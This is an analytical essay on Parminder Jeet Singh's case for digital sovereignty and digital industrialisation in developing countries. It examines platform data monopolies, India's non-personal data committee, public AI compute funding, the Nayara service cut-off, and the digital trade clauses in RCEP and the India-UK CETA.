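# Parminder Jeet Singh's case for digital sovereignty and digital industrialisation in the Global South

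## Singh's diagnosis: how data becomes economic dependence

Parminder Jeet Singh is an Indian researcher and activist who writes about how developing countries should govern the digital economy. Singh worked for many years at IT for Change, a non-profit in Bengaluru, and signs later newspaper essays as an independent researcher. Singh argues that developing countries should keep their digital sovereignty, meaning the ability to make and enforce their own rules for data, software, platforms and AI, and to avoid dependence on foreign suppliers. They should then use that freedom for digital industrialisation, which means building their own capacity to learn from data and applying it in every sector of the economy.

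Singh (2017) makes the economic argument most fully in *Digital Industrialisation in Developing Countries*, a long paper for the Commonwealth Secretariat that uses Bengaluru's start-ups as its main case. Singh presented a draft to a United Nations expert group on e-commerce in April 2018. Singh also wrote a shorter, angrier essay version for The Hindu while negotiators for a large Asian trade treaty were meeting in Hyderabad. In it, Singh warned that if India let the value of its data flow out, it would soon be subject to "digital colonisation".

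### Three phases

Singh starts by arguing that digitalisation puts digital intelligence at the centre of the economy, much as industrialisation put machine power there through the factory. Digital intelligence is his term for the knowledge of patterns drawn from data, including AI, that firms use to organise an economic activity. The counterpart of the factory is the sector platform, a digital service that coordinates a whole sector, such as urban transport or retail, using the data it collects there.

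The industry reached this point in three phases. In the software phase, Indian companies such as Infosys and Wipro wrote custom programs for large clients, mostly American, who ran them on their own machines. India did well from this work, though it rarely managed to sell its own software products, and Singh says the business levelled off around 2014-15. In the internet phase, clients rent programs that run in a distant data centre. Bengaluru and Chennai export a good deal of this software. Clients normally still own their data.

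Only the third phase is "digital" in Singh's sense. In this phase, the data matters more than the program, and the company sells the sector's own service instead of tools for the firms that provide it. Uber, for example, replaces the way a city organises taxis rather than supplying software to taxi companies.

### How a taxi app takes over a sector

A ride-hailing company begins with little more than a directory of drivers and passengers. It subsidises both groups because the app becomes more useful to each as the other grows. The app records where each trip starts and ends and what the passenger paid. With enough of these records, the company learns things about a city's transport that no driver, passenger or official knows.

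The company then uses that knowledge to run the sector. Singh quotes Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the European Court of Justice, who in 2017 called Uber "a genuine organiser and operator of urban transport services" and not a mere go-between. Szpunar reasoned that Uber sets prices and rules for drivers, which can direct them at least as effectively as an employer's orders. Because the company knows much more than drivers and passengers do, it can take a margin from both. In 2017, Uber and Ola drivers in Bengaluru were already protesting in the streets over fares and incentives that the companies changed at will.

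By this stage a rival has little chance. More trips give the company more data and better coordination, which bring it still more trips. The company keeps its data to itself, buys promising smaller firms and moves into related businesses such as parcel and food delivery. This leads to national dependence if the company or its investors are foreign, because the country then loses both the profits and control over data that Singh expects to stay valuable for decades. Of the eleven Indian start-ups worth more than a billion dollars in 2016, nine were platform companies, and Singh reports heavy investment in such firms from the United States, Japan and China.

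The 2017 paper treats the coordination as a great gain in efficiency, but Singh objects to private monopoly over it. In Singh's account, not all digital firms tend towards monopoly. For example, a company that runs an app for people with one chronic disease must keep improving it or lose its users to a better one.

This is a persuasive description of how platforms behave, but it is a thin measure of harm, because Singh expects "very huge" outflows of value without estimating them. Some of the evidence also fits a different diagnosis. Singh quotes with approval Ola's chief executive, who said that "the real fight is on capital, not innovation". If he is right, Uber's advantage was that it could afford heavy losses and its rivals could not, and access to the sector's data would not have saved them in the early years. Singh also notes that SoftBank, the Japanese investor, had put money into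 Uber and, at the same time, into its rivals elsewhere: Brazil's 99, China's Didi, India's Ola, and Grab, which serves South-East Asia. For Singh this shows how large the monopoly prize is. But it also shows that local companies had grown big enough to attract SoftBank, and that part of the profit would go abroad even though the companies were local.

### Is data still local?

The case for domestic industry rests on the contrast between global software and local data. A company that has written an office program for the American market can sell it in Nairobi at almost no extra cost, and few countries could make a better one. In 2017 Singh was therefore content to leave most software and internet services to the world market, as long as governments could regulate critical technologies and favour local firms in their own purchases. Data has no comparable template that can be reused across countries.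 It is "essentially local", in Singh's phrase, and the more specific it is, the more it is worth. Domestic firms therefore have a chance that they never had in operating systems or search engines, and governments, which have long experience of large data systems, can help by building public data infrastructure.

This argument has a gap, because the local character of data does not by itself favour domestic firms. Data from Bengaluru need not belong to anyone there, and Uber can collect it as easily as Ola can. Domestic firms have an opening only if they can match foreign funding, or if a government adopts something like Singh's policy and gives them legal access to data that a foreign platform would otherwise keep.

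Singh's essay in The Hindu raises a further difficulty. He stresses that digital intelligence is concentrated in a very few centres, and gives the example of Uber's "worldwide intelligence about urban transport". If what Uber learns in one city improves its service in the next, a firm with data from a single country starts at a disadvantage, even if that data is local. Singh is probably right that the records are local and that much of what a company can learn from them applies elsewhere.

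General-purpose AI models have enlarged the part of a sector's intelligence that can be used in other places. In Singh's 2017 account, a platform builds a separate "brain" for each sector from that sector's records. A company can now take one large model, trained on text, images and code from all over the world, and adapt it to tutoring or farm advice with instructions, reference documents and a modest number of examples. A local archive is therefore worth less than it was for work that draws on general knowledge, but it keeps its value where the answer depends on current local conditions. A dispatcher can't learn from general training data where the free taxis are at six this evening, and a lender can't learn from it which borrowers repaid last month. Singh's claim therefore still holds up well for urban transport, but rather poorly for tutoring.

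The claim about software has held up less well. Singh noted in 2017 that rented software was starting to need high-end computing and AI, both with "a marked centralisation tendency", but only to qualify an otherwise cheerful account of Indian exporters. A domestic platform with excellent local data may now have to rent the AI model that interprets that data from a foreign company that sells the same model to every other sector. Singh's later work moved towards this problem. IT for Change's *Parminder Jeet Singh* page summarises a 2020 proposal to separate the data, cloud and intelligence layers of the big technology companies, and an essay from the same year that treats control over AI as the likely basis of economic power.

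### The comparison with industrialisation

If digitalisation is to this century what the factory was to the nineteenth, it ought to move workers into more productive jobs. Banga, Harbansh and Singh, in *Digitalisation and structural change*, tested this in 2026 with data on 51 economies from 1990 to 2018. (The third author is Surendar Singh, a different person.) They split the growth of labour productivity into two parts:

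$$\Delta P_t=\sum_i \theta_{i,t-k}\,\Delta p_{i,t}+\sum_i p_{i,t}\,\Delta\theta_{i,t}$$

Here *p* is output per worker in sector *i* and *θ* is that sector's share of employment. The first sum is growth inside sectors. The second is structural change, which is positive when workers move from low-productivity to high-productivity sectors. Structural change averaged about 0.3 percentage points a year in the sample.

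Banga and colleagues estimated how this second part varies with the share of people who have internet access. They controlled for fixed differences between countries and between years, and for foreign investment, schooling and each country's place in global supply chains. The main coefficient is 0.137, significant only at the 10% level; with further controls it rises to 0.18 and is significant at the 5% level. They report this as a gain of 0.14 to 0.18 for each doubling of internet access. This looks like a slip, because a doubling gives about 0.10 to 0.12 if they used natural logarithms for internet access, as they did for labour productivity. Even the smaller figure is a third of the average rate of structural change, so the effect would matter if it is real.

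It is harder to say whether the relationship is causal, because richer and faster-changing economies also get online sooner. To address this, the authors replaced each country's actual internet access with a prediction based on its region's average and its own past access. The estimates rose to between 0.20 and 0.34. But a regional boom could both raise internet access and move workers, which weakens the method.

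The finding on factories fits Singh's analogy poorly. A rise of ten percentage points in internet access is associated with a fall of roughly 0.4 to 0.8 points in manufacturing's share of employment, which averages 11%. The result holds when Banga and colleagues exclude high-income countries, though they find no effect in sub-Saharan Africa. The gain in structural change comes almost entirely from 19 mainly agrarian economies. They conclude that workers are moving straight from farms to services, and they worry that most will end up in traditional services with smaller productivity gains. Naude (2021) had similarly argued, in a University of Johannesburg working paper, that the digital revolution has made industrialisation harder.

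The study does not settle Singh's argument about dependence, because internet access is a poor measure of what he means by digital industrialisation. A country whose citizens all use a foreign taxi app can score the same on internet access as a country with its own platforms. The data also end in 2018, before general-purpose AI models came into wide use. The study does count against the hope, which Singh never held, that getting online can take the place of industrialisation.

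One result relates more closely to Singh's concern with countries' positions in the value chain. Countries that supply inputs for other countries' exports see more structural change, and countries that rely on imported inputs for their own exports see less. But a few bad values may be driving the estimate, so it is not reliable support for his argument. The measure of supplied inputs is a share of exports and should not exceed 1, yet it reaches 17.81 in the paper's summary table.

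### Losing value and losing access

In Singh's taxi example, money and control are gradually lost while the service keeps working. Dependence can also cause a service to stop, as it did for an Indian oil company in July 2025.

Nayara Energy, which is 49.13% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, has about 8% of India's refining capacity. The European Union sanctioned Nayara's refinery on 18 July 2025, S&P Global reported, and within days Microsoft suspended its services to the company. Nayara said it had lost access to its own data and tools despite having paid for its licences in full, according to the news agency PTI in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It sued Microsoft and meanwhile turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's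 Rediff*. Microsoft restored all services, including email, on 30 July, shortly before the Delhi High Court was to hear the case, PTI reported in ThePrint's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara, lawsuit disposed of* (2025).

The German software company SAP withheld support for far longer. Its Indian subsidiary stopped supporting Nayara's business software in the same month, and Nayara complained that it could not install updates for new tax rules. The court did not order SAP India to resume until September 2026, according to Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026). The judge provisionally held that Indian law governed the contract and that the subsidiary could provide the service even if its German parent feared prosecution in Europe.

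Neither supplier was a sector platform, and Nayara was a paying customer with a clear claim to its own data. In 2017 Singh regarded such arrangements as largely unproblematic. He saw "no danger" that Northern suppliers would withdraw technology from countries that refused further trade concessions, because each extra sale costs a supplier so little. That reasoning is commercially sound, but it does not cover a supplier that wants the sale and fears its own government.

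The two kinds of dependence also call for different remedies. A domestic taxi platform keeps more of the fares in the country, but if it runs on a foreign cloud, it is as exposed to a cut-off as Nayara was. To protect itself against a cut-off, a country needs a second supplier, copies of its data that it can still access, and contracts that its own courts can enforce, preferably quickly.

### Two suppliers, and models that anyone can download

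In a 2017 essay in The Hindu, Singh described the United States and China as the world's only two successful models of a digital economy. He relayed an unnamed Chinese businessman's forecast that most countries would have to bargain with whichever of the two supplied their AI and would become its economic dependants. In 2023 ECDPM, a European think tank on development policy, counted the European Union as a third established digital power, which is fair if power means writing rules that others must follow. For making AI models, Singh's description still holds in late 2026. The strongest models available to the public are American, and the best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind.

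The downloadable models do change the bargain that the businessman had in mind. An Indian hospital group or state government can run one on its own machines and train it further on local records without paying its developer for each use. Nobody in Beijing or Washington can switch that copy off, but later versions depend on a Chinese company's willingness to keep giving its work away, and the chips to run the models still come from abroad.

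The same models do less to counter the loss of value, because Uber can download them too. When every competitor has a similar model at a similar price, the advantage goes back to whoever holds the live records and the customers, which in ride-hailing is the existing platform.

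## The industrial policy: public infrastructure, shared data and domestic AI

A government that wants domestic companies to compete with an established platform has to find a way to give them the platform's live data. Singh's industrial policy starts with more familiar measures, but much of it leads up to this problem.

In 2017, Singh listed five elements of a digital industrial policy. The first is enabling law, so that courts recognise electronic contracts, signatures and payments. The second is support for start-ups and other domestic digital firms. The third is public digital and data infrastructure, which he considers the most important and the most neglected. The fourth is regulation of platforms that are about to control a whole sector, including rules on how they use data and which neighbouring businesses they may enter. The fifth is platforms run by governments or communities in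 a few key areas.

Singh has fairly modest expectations of start-ups. Indian governments began to offer them tax breaks, incubators and quick registration only after the boom of 2014 had begun, and an investor in Bengaluru told him that no really successful company had yet come out of an incubator. *Digital economy policies for developing countries* (Singh, 2018) advises most founders to aim lower than a global breakthrough. Singh argues that late industrialisers mostly copied business models and technology from abroad, and that digital firms can do the same for a domestic or regional market. Established companies can do some of the copying, because they know their sector and have money where venture capital is scarce. Ashok Leyland, the Indian truck maker, was building an online marketplace for goods transport, for example. Singh acknowledges that companies find it hard to disrupt their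 own business from within, so he suggests pairing them with start-ups.

The government can also be an early customer. Singh says Alibaba, the Chinese retail platform, relied considerably on government purchases in its early stages. But the 2015 Reuters story he cites has a headline about Alibaba's cloud-computing business. Alibaba was already very large by then, so the example is better evidence that government purchases help a large company enter a new market than that they can create a platform.

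### Three kinds of public infrastructure

The first kind of infrastructure supports digital transactions in general. Singh points to IndiaStack, a set of programming interfaces that the government built with a Bengaluru non-profit called iSPIRT. It includes Aadhaar, a biometric identity number that more than 95% of Indians had by 2017, and the Unified Payments Interface, which moves money between banks and digital wallets without going through a card company. Indian mobile companies must check the identity of every new customer. According to Singh, each check used to cost around 200 rupees and take days, and Aadhaar cut that to a few rupees and a few minutes.

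A second kind of infrastructure, for personal data, would let people control their records and still get some economic value from them. IndiaStack's developers were working on electronic consent, which lets a person give a company access to particular records for a limited time. The third kind holds the core data of a sector, such as farming or health, for any business in that sector to use. Singh expects governments to eventually analyse this data themselves and publish what they learn.

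He also expects such systems to be fairly quick and cheap to build, at least compared with laying cables, and thinks governments lack concepts and political will more than money. His argument is convincing for data that a government already has or can collect by running the system itself. India's tax network receives businesses' transaction accounts because the law requires them to file, but no law requires Uber to report its trips.

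Singh's examples come closest to a complete policy in farming. By 2017, Monsanto and John Deere were collecting farm data on a large scale and using it to build private platforms in rich countries. The Indian government was planning a public alternative, FarmerZone, which would pool data on weather, pests, soil and irrigation and turn it into daily advice for farmers. A small company could then use the public data to start advising growers of a single crop, without first selling equipment to thousands of farms.

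Singh also describes a public platform for selling crops. By 2016, the state of Karnataka had brought 105 wholesale markets onto one electronic trading platform, where private traders could register. The central government copied the model as the National Agriculture Market, starting with 21 markets in eight states and planning to reach 585 by March 2018. In this model, government runs the sector's marketplace, as Amazon does in retail. Singh calls the platform rather successful, but he gives figures for the markets that joined and none for what farmers earned.

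FarmerZone would still lack the data that John Deere's machines record in the fields. The government could get that data only if the company shared it voluntarily or a law required it to.

### Who owns the data about a community?

Singh has little faith that companies will share data out of goodwill. In *Data Sharing Requires a Data Commons Framework Law*, Singh and his IT for Change colleague Anita Gurumurthy (2020) note that the AI strategies of Britain, France and India all call for wider data sharing but mostly rely on companies to agree to it. Companies do share some data. In *Economic Governance of Data*, Singh and Gurumurthy (2021) mention that Waymo, Google's sister company, released training data for self-driving cars on condition that nobody used it commercially. But a dominant company has no reason to give its best data to a future competitor.

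The case for compelling companies to share data rests partly on an analogy with infrastructure. In the early industrial period, mining and manufacturing companies kept railways for their own use, and telephone companies refused to connect their rivals' calls, until regulators intervened. IT for Change's *Treating Data as Commons* applies the same reasoning to data, arguing that if every business in a sector can use the sector's data, companies have to compete on the service they build with it.

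The other part of the case is about rights to data. Singh and Gurumurthy divide data into four categories. Personal data identifies someone, and that person holds most of the rights to it. Public data comes from government agencies. Private data arises substantially inside a company, which may keep it. Everything else is community data, such as anonymised records of a city's journeys or readings of a district's soil. At present, whoever collects community data controls it by default. Singh and Gurumurthy want the community to hold the primary economic rights instead, with the collector as custodian and a trustee acting for the community. For a town or district, the trustee might be the nearest unit of government.

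They propose a framework law and a National Data Trust to apply it. The trust would decide which data a company must share free of charge, which it must share on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms (a standard borrowed from patent licensing), and which it may sell in a regulated market. A company that had added substantial value could get better terms, and perhaps exclusive use for a limited period. Existing practices would remain lawful until the government made rules for a type of data or a sector.

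Singh and Gurumurthy draw on Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared pastures, forests and water, where one person's use leaves less for others. They argue that data is also "rivalrous" in this sense because it is tied to computers and systems that a few companies control. This is the weakest step in the argument, because if Uber copies its trip records to a competitor, Uber still has them and loses only the advantage of being the sole holder. The Indian government committee on which Singh served took the opposite view, that many organisations can use the same data without degrading it. That view makes a better case for sharing, though it means that much of the comparison with pastures no longer holds.

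The community is also hard to identify. In a city's taxi trade, it could be the drivers, the passengers or all the residents, who want different things. In a 2021 paper, Singh and Gurumurthy imagine Uber drivers forming a data cooperative and using their collective rights to bargain with the company, to the point of practically co-owning the platform. A city government acting as trustee might prefer lower fares or less traffic.

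### The Gopalakrishnan committee

India came close to trying this. In September 2019 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) appointed an eight-member committee to advise it on regulating non-personal data, meaning data that does not identify anyone. Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of Infosys, chaired the committee. The official list published by SCC Online includes Singh as the member from IT for Change, and DSCI's *Member Consultation* lists him as its executive director. The president of NASSCOM, the main software industry association, was also a member.

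The committee published its first draft in July 2020. IT for Change's *Data is an Economic Resource* explains how sharing would have worked. Any business that handled data above a certain threshold would register and list the kinds of community data it collected. Start-ups could search the lists and request the data they needed, and a new Non-Personal Data Authority could enforce legitimate requests. Companies would not have to share data about their own processes and materials. IT for Change writes enthusiastically about the proposal, but it had a seat on the committee.

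After more than 1,500 responses the committee retreated a long way. The revised version, MeitY's *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020), dates from December. It no longer gives one private company a general right to demand data from another. Compulsory sharing survives only for "high-value datasets" that serve the public good, and the procedure is longer:

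1. Companies above the threshold register and disclose the names of the data fields they collect. Organisations registered in India can search this directory but can't download it.
2. A government body or non-profit applies to become trustee of a particular dataset. It has to show a public benefit, the technical capacity to run the dataset and support from a minimum number of community organisations.
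3. The trustee requests the relevant data from the companies that hold it. They may charge for anonymising and processing it, but not for having collected it.
4. If a company refuses, the Authority decides.
5. Any organisation registered in India can then ask the trustee for access, for a nominal fee.

The committee's example for transport is a dataset of city traffic, with the Directorate of Urban Land Transport as trustee and ride-hailing companies and the police as suppliers. This would be useful for planning bus routes but much less useful to a new taxi company, which needs to know what passengers pay and where demand is building up now. The committee exempted trade secrets, and Uber would surely say that its fares and dispatch records qualify. The scheme would not favour domestic firms as such, since the Indian subsidiary of a foreign platform is also an organisation registered in India.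 Software and cloud companies, including those in India's large outsourcing industry, would not have to share data they process for clients.

### A new licence raj?

Two weeks after the July draft, Anirudh Burman of the think tank Carnegie India attacked it in an Indian Express article, *Regulations Proposed by Draft Report on Non-Personal Data Need a Relook* (2020). He warned of a "licence-permit raj" for data, a reference to the industrial permit system India began to dismantle in 1991. He argued that the committee had not shown why competition law was inadequate, or produced evidence that compulsory sharing increases innovation. He said compulsory sharing amounted to expropriation, which discourages companies from investing. He also expected firms to stay small to remain below the threshold, as Indian manufacturers had done under earlier rules.

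Taken literally, the objection about licences does not apply to the December draft, which made registration a one-time disclosure that requires no permission. Singh replies to some of the other objections in his papers. On property, Singh and Gurumurthy say that a company has no clearly recognised intellectual property right in data it collected from other people, so there is little to expropriate. On competition law, Singh argues that regulators act too slowly. For example, Google kept its position after the European Commission fined it €4.34 billion in 2018 over its Android system.

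Singh's answer to Burman is weaker on investment and thresholds. Singh and Gurumurthy suggest easier terms for businesses below a certain size, which is the kind of cut-off that Burman says keeps firms small. They also give no evidence that compelled sharing produces new competitors, and their case rests mainly on showing that voluntary sharing does not. Burman's complaint about evidence therefore stands, although his own evidence on property rights is about the economy in general, not data.

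The question remains untested in India because the country has not passed the new national law that the committee strongly recommended. In *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India*, an article from Oxford University Press, Mishra and Agarwal (2026) describe a framework that still consists largely of government policies, without binding legislation. They credit the government with innovative features, including nationwide data-sharing platforms. But they say that the role of data intermediaries, such as trustees, remains unclear, that privacy protection is insufficient, and that businesses can't tell what the state may demand of them.

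Their point about privacy concerns the basis of the scheme. Someone who combines several anonymised datasets can often identify the people in them, and generative AI is making this easier. Even where no individual is identifiable, a government or company can single out a religious or ethnic group from its patterns of behaviour. The committee knew about the risk of re-identification and wanted people to be able to opt out before a company anonymised their data. An opt-out does little to protect a group, since its patterns remain visible when a few members use it.

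In 2020 IT for Change thought India could "steal a march over the EU" with a data law, but Burman objected that no country had concrete plans to regulate non-personal data. The European Union has since passed a Data Governance Act and a Data Act.

### Separating the layers

Sharing data leaves the big companies intact, but in June 2020 Singh also proposed dividing them. *Breaking up Big Tech* (Singh, 2020) distinguishes four layers of a digital business: collecting data, storing and processing it in the cloud, turning it into digital intelligence, and selling services to consumers. A company that controls all four can use each to strengthen the others. For instance, a cloud provider may learn from its clients' data and then compete with them.

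Fines and orders to behave better require a regulator to keep monitoring systems it can't easily inspect. Barring a company from operating in two layers at once reduces the need for monitoring. Singh presents full separation as an ideal type and would let regulators choose which layers to separate in a given sector.

In Singh's transport example, Google could develop AI for mobility from its maps and driving data, but would have to offer it to car makers and to fleets such as Uber on equal terms. Google could not make cars or run a fleet. Uber could build AI for its own operations, but could not sell AI to other ride-hailing companies. In his health care example, several hospitals keep their patients' records on their own machines and train a model together by exchanging only what the model has learned, a technique called federated learning. The hospitals jointly own the model, and a trust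 maintains it for them.

Singh concedes that separation might make AI somewhat less powerful, and accepts this so that AI can be distributed. He also recognises that a specialised AI supplier could become a monopoly even if it never dealt with consumers. This second worry has become the more serious one, because the developers of general-purpose models, whose feasibility he called "suspect" in 2020, now supply every sector and also sell directly to the public. Under Singh's rule, a company like OpenAI would have to give up either its chatbot or its business of supplying models to others, but there would still be very few leading suppliers. A developing country also can't break up an American company like Google, though it can restrict what the company does on its territory.

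### Computing power

The hospitals in Singh's example need computing power to train their model. In his 2017 paper, Singh trusted the world market to supply cloud services, with one exception. Small players would struggle to buy high-end computing, so governments might have to provide it. By 2020 he had made such provision a general condition for open AI. He observed that the large companies were giving away their AI software because they knew that few others had the data and computing power to use it fully. OpenAI started as a non-profit and later set up a for-profit arm, largely to pay for computing.

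India's government has since funded computing power for AI. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. Part of the money subsidises the rent that start-ups, researchers and public bodies pay for AI chips. The mission first aimed for a pool of 10,000 chips, and by late 2025 it had more than 38,000. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam presented two language models that it had trained with the mission's support. The larger has 105 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

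The mission comes close to the access Singh wanted, since small firms can rent chips they could not otherwise afford. But it is less public than his word "infrastructure" implies. Private data-centre companies own the chips, most of which are Nvidia products, and the whole five-year budget is a small fraction of what one leading American company spends on computing in a year. In Singh's hospital scheme, the institutions that supply the data also own the model, whereas a chip subsidy gives them no such right, and the developer keeps the model unless the terms of support say otherwise.

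The mission also helps most in fields where data was never the main obstacle. Sarvam can train a language model on text it gathers or buys. A company that wants to compete with Uber in Bengaluru can now rent chips cheaply but still has no legal claim to Uber's trip records.

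## Trade agreements and the freedom to make digital policy

If India passed a law giving Uber's competitors access to Uber's trip records, a later parliament could amend or repeal it. A trade agreement is much harder to change, because the other governments that signed it can hold India to its terms. Singh therefore wants developing countries to protect their policy space, meaning their freedom to choose domestic policies where no treaty restricts them.

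### What a digital trade chapter rules out

Many recent trade agreements have a chapter on digital trade. Most of it is uncontroversial, such as the rules that make electronic contracts legally valid. The disputes are mostly about four clauses. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact in force since 2018, has an influential version of each:

- Under a clause on the free flow of data, a government commits not to restrict the movement of data across its borders for business, usually with exceptions.
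- Under a clause on computing facilities, it can't make foreign companies use local servers as a condition of doing business.
- A source code clause stops it from demanding the program text of foreign software as the price of entering the market. This limits source code access, a regulator's right to inspect the program text of software sold or used in its territory.
- A clause on customs duties rules out tariffs on software, films and other products that arrive over the internet.

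The CPTPP still allows a government to restrict data transfers or require local servers for a legitimate public purpose, as long as the restriction is not arbitrary or a disguised barrier to trade and goes no further than necessary. A privacy law can often meet these conditions, but a rule that kept transport data in the country so that local companies could build on it would probably fail, because the clauses exist to prevent governments from favouring local companies in this way.

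A government bound by all four clauses could still carry out much of Singh's industrial policy. None of them directly stops it from ordering Uber to share its records, building a public farm database or subsidising AI chips. They matter when a policy depends on keeping data in the country, taxing digital imports or checking foreign software before it goes on sale.

### Singh's case for waiting

In his 2017 essay in The Hindu, Singh argued that data is not a single thing whose free flow countries could agree on. The data behind banking, defence and health services has little in common with the data behind social media, so he thought it misleading to present the free flow of data as if it were the free flow of information. He thought countries could sensibly negotiate about digital services, one kind at a time, but that even this was premature when AI was only starting to change those services.

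Trade law partly supports Singh. In most agreements, governments open their service industries sector by sector, while a clause on data flows covers nearly every sector. But sorting data by type is expensive for companies. In a 2022 survey for the OECD and WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), 70% of respondents said that separating their data by type or country of origin would be costly.

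An October 2019 essay in The Hindu adds that a country should settle who owns data before it lets the data leave. Chinmaya IAS, an exam-coaching institute, reprinted the essay as *Taking national data seriously* without naming its author, but the argument is very close to Singh's. The author points out that India had not yet decided how to classify data, who has rights in it or when companies must share it. If India promised free flow first, it would have to make those decisions fit the promise.

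Singh concluded in 2018 that developing countries should industrialise digitally before they make commitments on digital trade. His model is China, which built up its companies in a large home market before they went abroad. But he gives no test for when a country is ready, so his advice could justify waiting indefinitely. China's example is also of limited use to a country of ten million people, which lacks such a large home market.

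### The Asian pact that India left

Singh wrote the 2017 essay about the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which sixteen Asian and Pacific countries were then negotiating. He feared that governments would hand global digital companies a "blank cheque" because few negotiators understood what they were giving up.

By October 2019 the talks were nearly over. The second essay warned that a free-flow commitment, "however cleverly worded", would take away most of India's policy space on data. It argued that some data should stay in the country and some should move freely, and that refusing to sign would leave that choice with India.

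Biswas (2019) reported in *RCEP deal creates giant new FTA in Asia Pacific as India stands aside* that the other fifteen countries concluded the deal in November without India. Singh wanted this result, but India probably did not stay out for his reasons, because its main worry was cheap imports, above all from China.

The final text was also much softer than the warnings suggested. RCEP has clauses on data flows and computing facilities, but each government decides for itself whether a restriction is necessary for a public purpose. Members can't take disputes about the chapter to the pact's arbitration panels, although they agreed to review that exemption later. The phrase "however cleverly worded" was therefore too strong, because the wording matters a great deal.

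### The American retreat of 2023

In October 2023, the United States withdrew its demands at the World Trade Organization (WTO) for free data flows, a ban on localisation requirements and protection for source code. American trade officials said they wanted to leave room for the debate at home about regulating big technology companies. Opponents of these clauses saw this as a remarkable concession because the US had done more than any other country to spread them.

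*What Has Been Missed is India's Digital Sovereignty* (2025), by the coaching institute Vajiram & Ravi, summarises an August 2025 essay in The Hindu that explains the American retreat. The summary doesn't name the essay's author either, though the argument is again close to Singh's. In the essay's account, the Americans retreated on source code because they recognised that their own regulators and police might need access to it. They retreated on data flows because they had come to see a need for digital protectionism as technology and geopolitics changed.

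A government that wants room to regulate has some reason to leave other countries the same room, but one that wants to protect its lead can abandon a general rule and still press weaker partners to open their markets. American demands on India in 2026 fit the protectionist reading better, but they came from a new administration, so they are weak evidence of what the old one intended.

Other WTO members finished an e-commerce agreement that does not ban demands for source code. In July 2026, the US and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning the agreement's legal status at the WTO, while Singapore and China defended the interim arrangements, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

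### What India agreed with Britain

India accepted a source code clause in its Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) with the United Kingdom. The two governments signed the agreement on 24 July 2025, and it took effect on 15 July 2026. Trade Notes' *India-UK CETA*, by a former Australian government trade lawyer, calls the agreement's Chapter 12 the most ambitious digital trade chapter India had agreed to.

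Critics first attacked the source code clause. Sadhana Sanjay of IT for Change called it "a shocking surrender of digital sovereignty" in Rural Voice's *India-UK CETA*, and said it covers all imported software, not just mass-market products. Article 12.15, in the text published by the World Trade Institute, is narrower. It bars each government from requiring access to source code "owned by a person of the other Party". It therefore doesn't protect software owned by an American company, unless perhaps the company holds the rights through a British subsidiary.

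The exceptions are also broad. A regulator, court or designated testing body can demand source code for an investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case. The chapter doesn't apply to government procurement, so it doesn't prevent a ministry from requiring access to source code when it buys software. A separate security exception allows any action that India "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, including communications and power networks, unless the action is a disguised restriction on trade.

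The August 2025 essay makes a better objection, that India gave up the right to demand source code before anything has gone wrong. A rule requiring every British software company to hand over its code before selling in India does look unlawful under Article 12.15, unless India can justify it on security grounds. It is less clear whether the article bars a check on one product before its approval. Such a check could count as an "inspection" or "examination", and the mention of testing bodies suggests that the negotiators had some routine checks in mind.

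The clause probably matters less for AI than Sanjay fears. It protects algorithms in source code, but India can still require a company to explain an algorithm in writing. A large AI model's behaviour depends mostly on the numbers it learned in training, which Article 12.15 does not mention. A regulator would usually learn more by testing the model than by reading the program that runs it.

Rural Voice reported that India had agreed to open up data held by government institutions, with no restrictions on copying or commercial use, and quoted Singh calling this "an extraordinary surrender of our data sovereignty". Article 12.12 does not support that description. It encourages each government to publish more data and requires a procedure for requesting particular data, but does not oblige India to grant requests. When India does publish data, it must "endeavour to avoid" conditions that unduly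 restrict reuse. Intellectual property and personal data laws still apply.

I think a weaker version of Singh's complaint holds up if one looks at his own industrial policy. Suppose India published soil and weather data for its farm-advice companies and barred British companies from using it. Britain could object that India was not even trying to avoid such restrictions. India could instead keep the data unpublished and license it selectively, but then it would lose some of the benefits of an open public resource.

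India made no binding commitment on data flows or localisation. But if India accepts rules on these subjects in another trade agreement, Article 12.20 lets Britain require consultations on adding similar rules to CETA. India would have to negotiate but could refuse to add them. The clause may soon matter, because Outlook Business' *India may open up digital rules for US trade deal* lists data flows and localisation among the subjects of India's recent agreement with the European Union. However, that agreement may cover these subjects without binding India, and George and Kishore (2026), in *Digital gaps to fill in trade pacts*, regard it as thinner than the British one.

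India also kept its freedom to charge customs duties on digital products and most of its ability to favour domestic suppliers in government contracts. The latter matters to Singh because he wants the state to be an early customer. According to the Indian Ministry of Commerce's *Synopsis of Key Chapters of India-UK Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA)* (2025), British companies can bid for central government contracts above about 5.5 crore rupees (around $600,000), but Indian suppliers retain their preference. The commitment does not cover state governments or the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology.

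### The case for the agreement

The Indian government defends the agreement by saying that it gained access to British markets and kept its freedom to make policy on data. Britain made commitments in 137 service sub-sectors, including IT, and India in 108. The ministry also expects about 75,000 Indian workers on temporary postings, and their employers, to benefit from a companion agreement that exempts them from British social security contributions for three years. The British government emphasises the protection for software owners and, in *UK-India CETA Chapter 12* (2025), the chance to negotiate on data later.

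George and Kishore welcome the chapter but think it is too modest. India's 2023 data protection law lets companies send personal data to any country that the government has not restricted, and by August 2026 it had restricted none. On this view, a binding commitment would place little burden on India, since it would mostly confirm existing practice.

Singh's case depends on rejecting treaty commitments to allow data transfers. A government that allows transfers today can restrict them later, when it has a domestic industry to protect or discovers a new use for the data. A treaty would remove that option. How valuable the option is to India depends on how likely India is to use it well, and the fate of its non-personal data proposals gives some reason to doubt that it would.

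### American pressure in 2026

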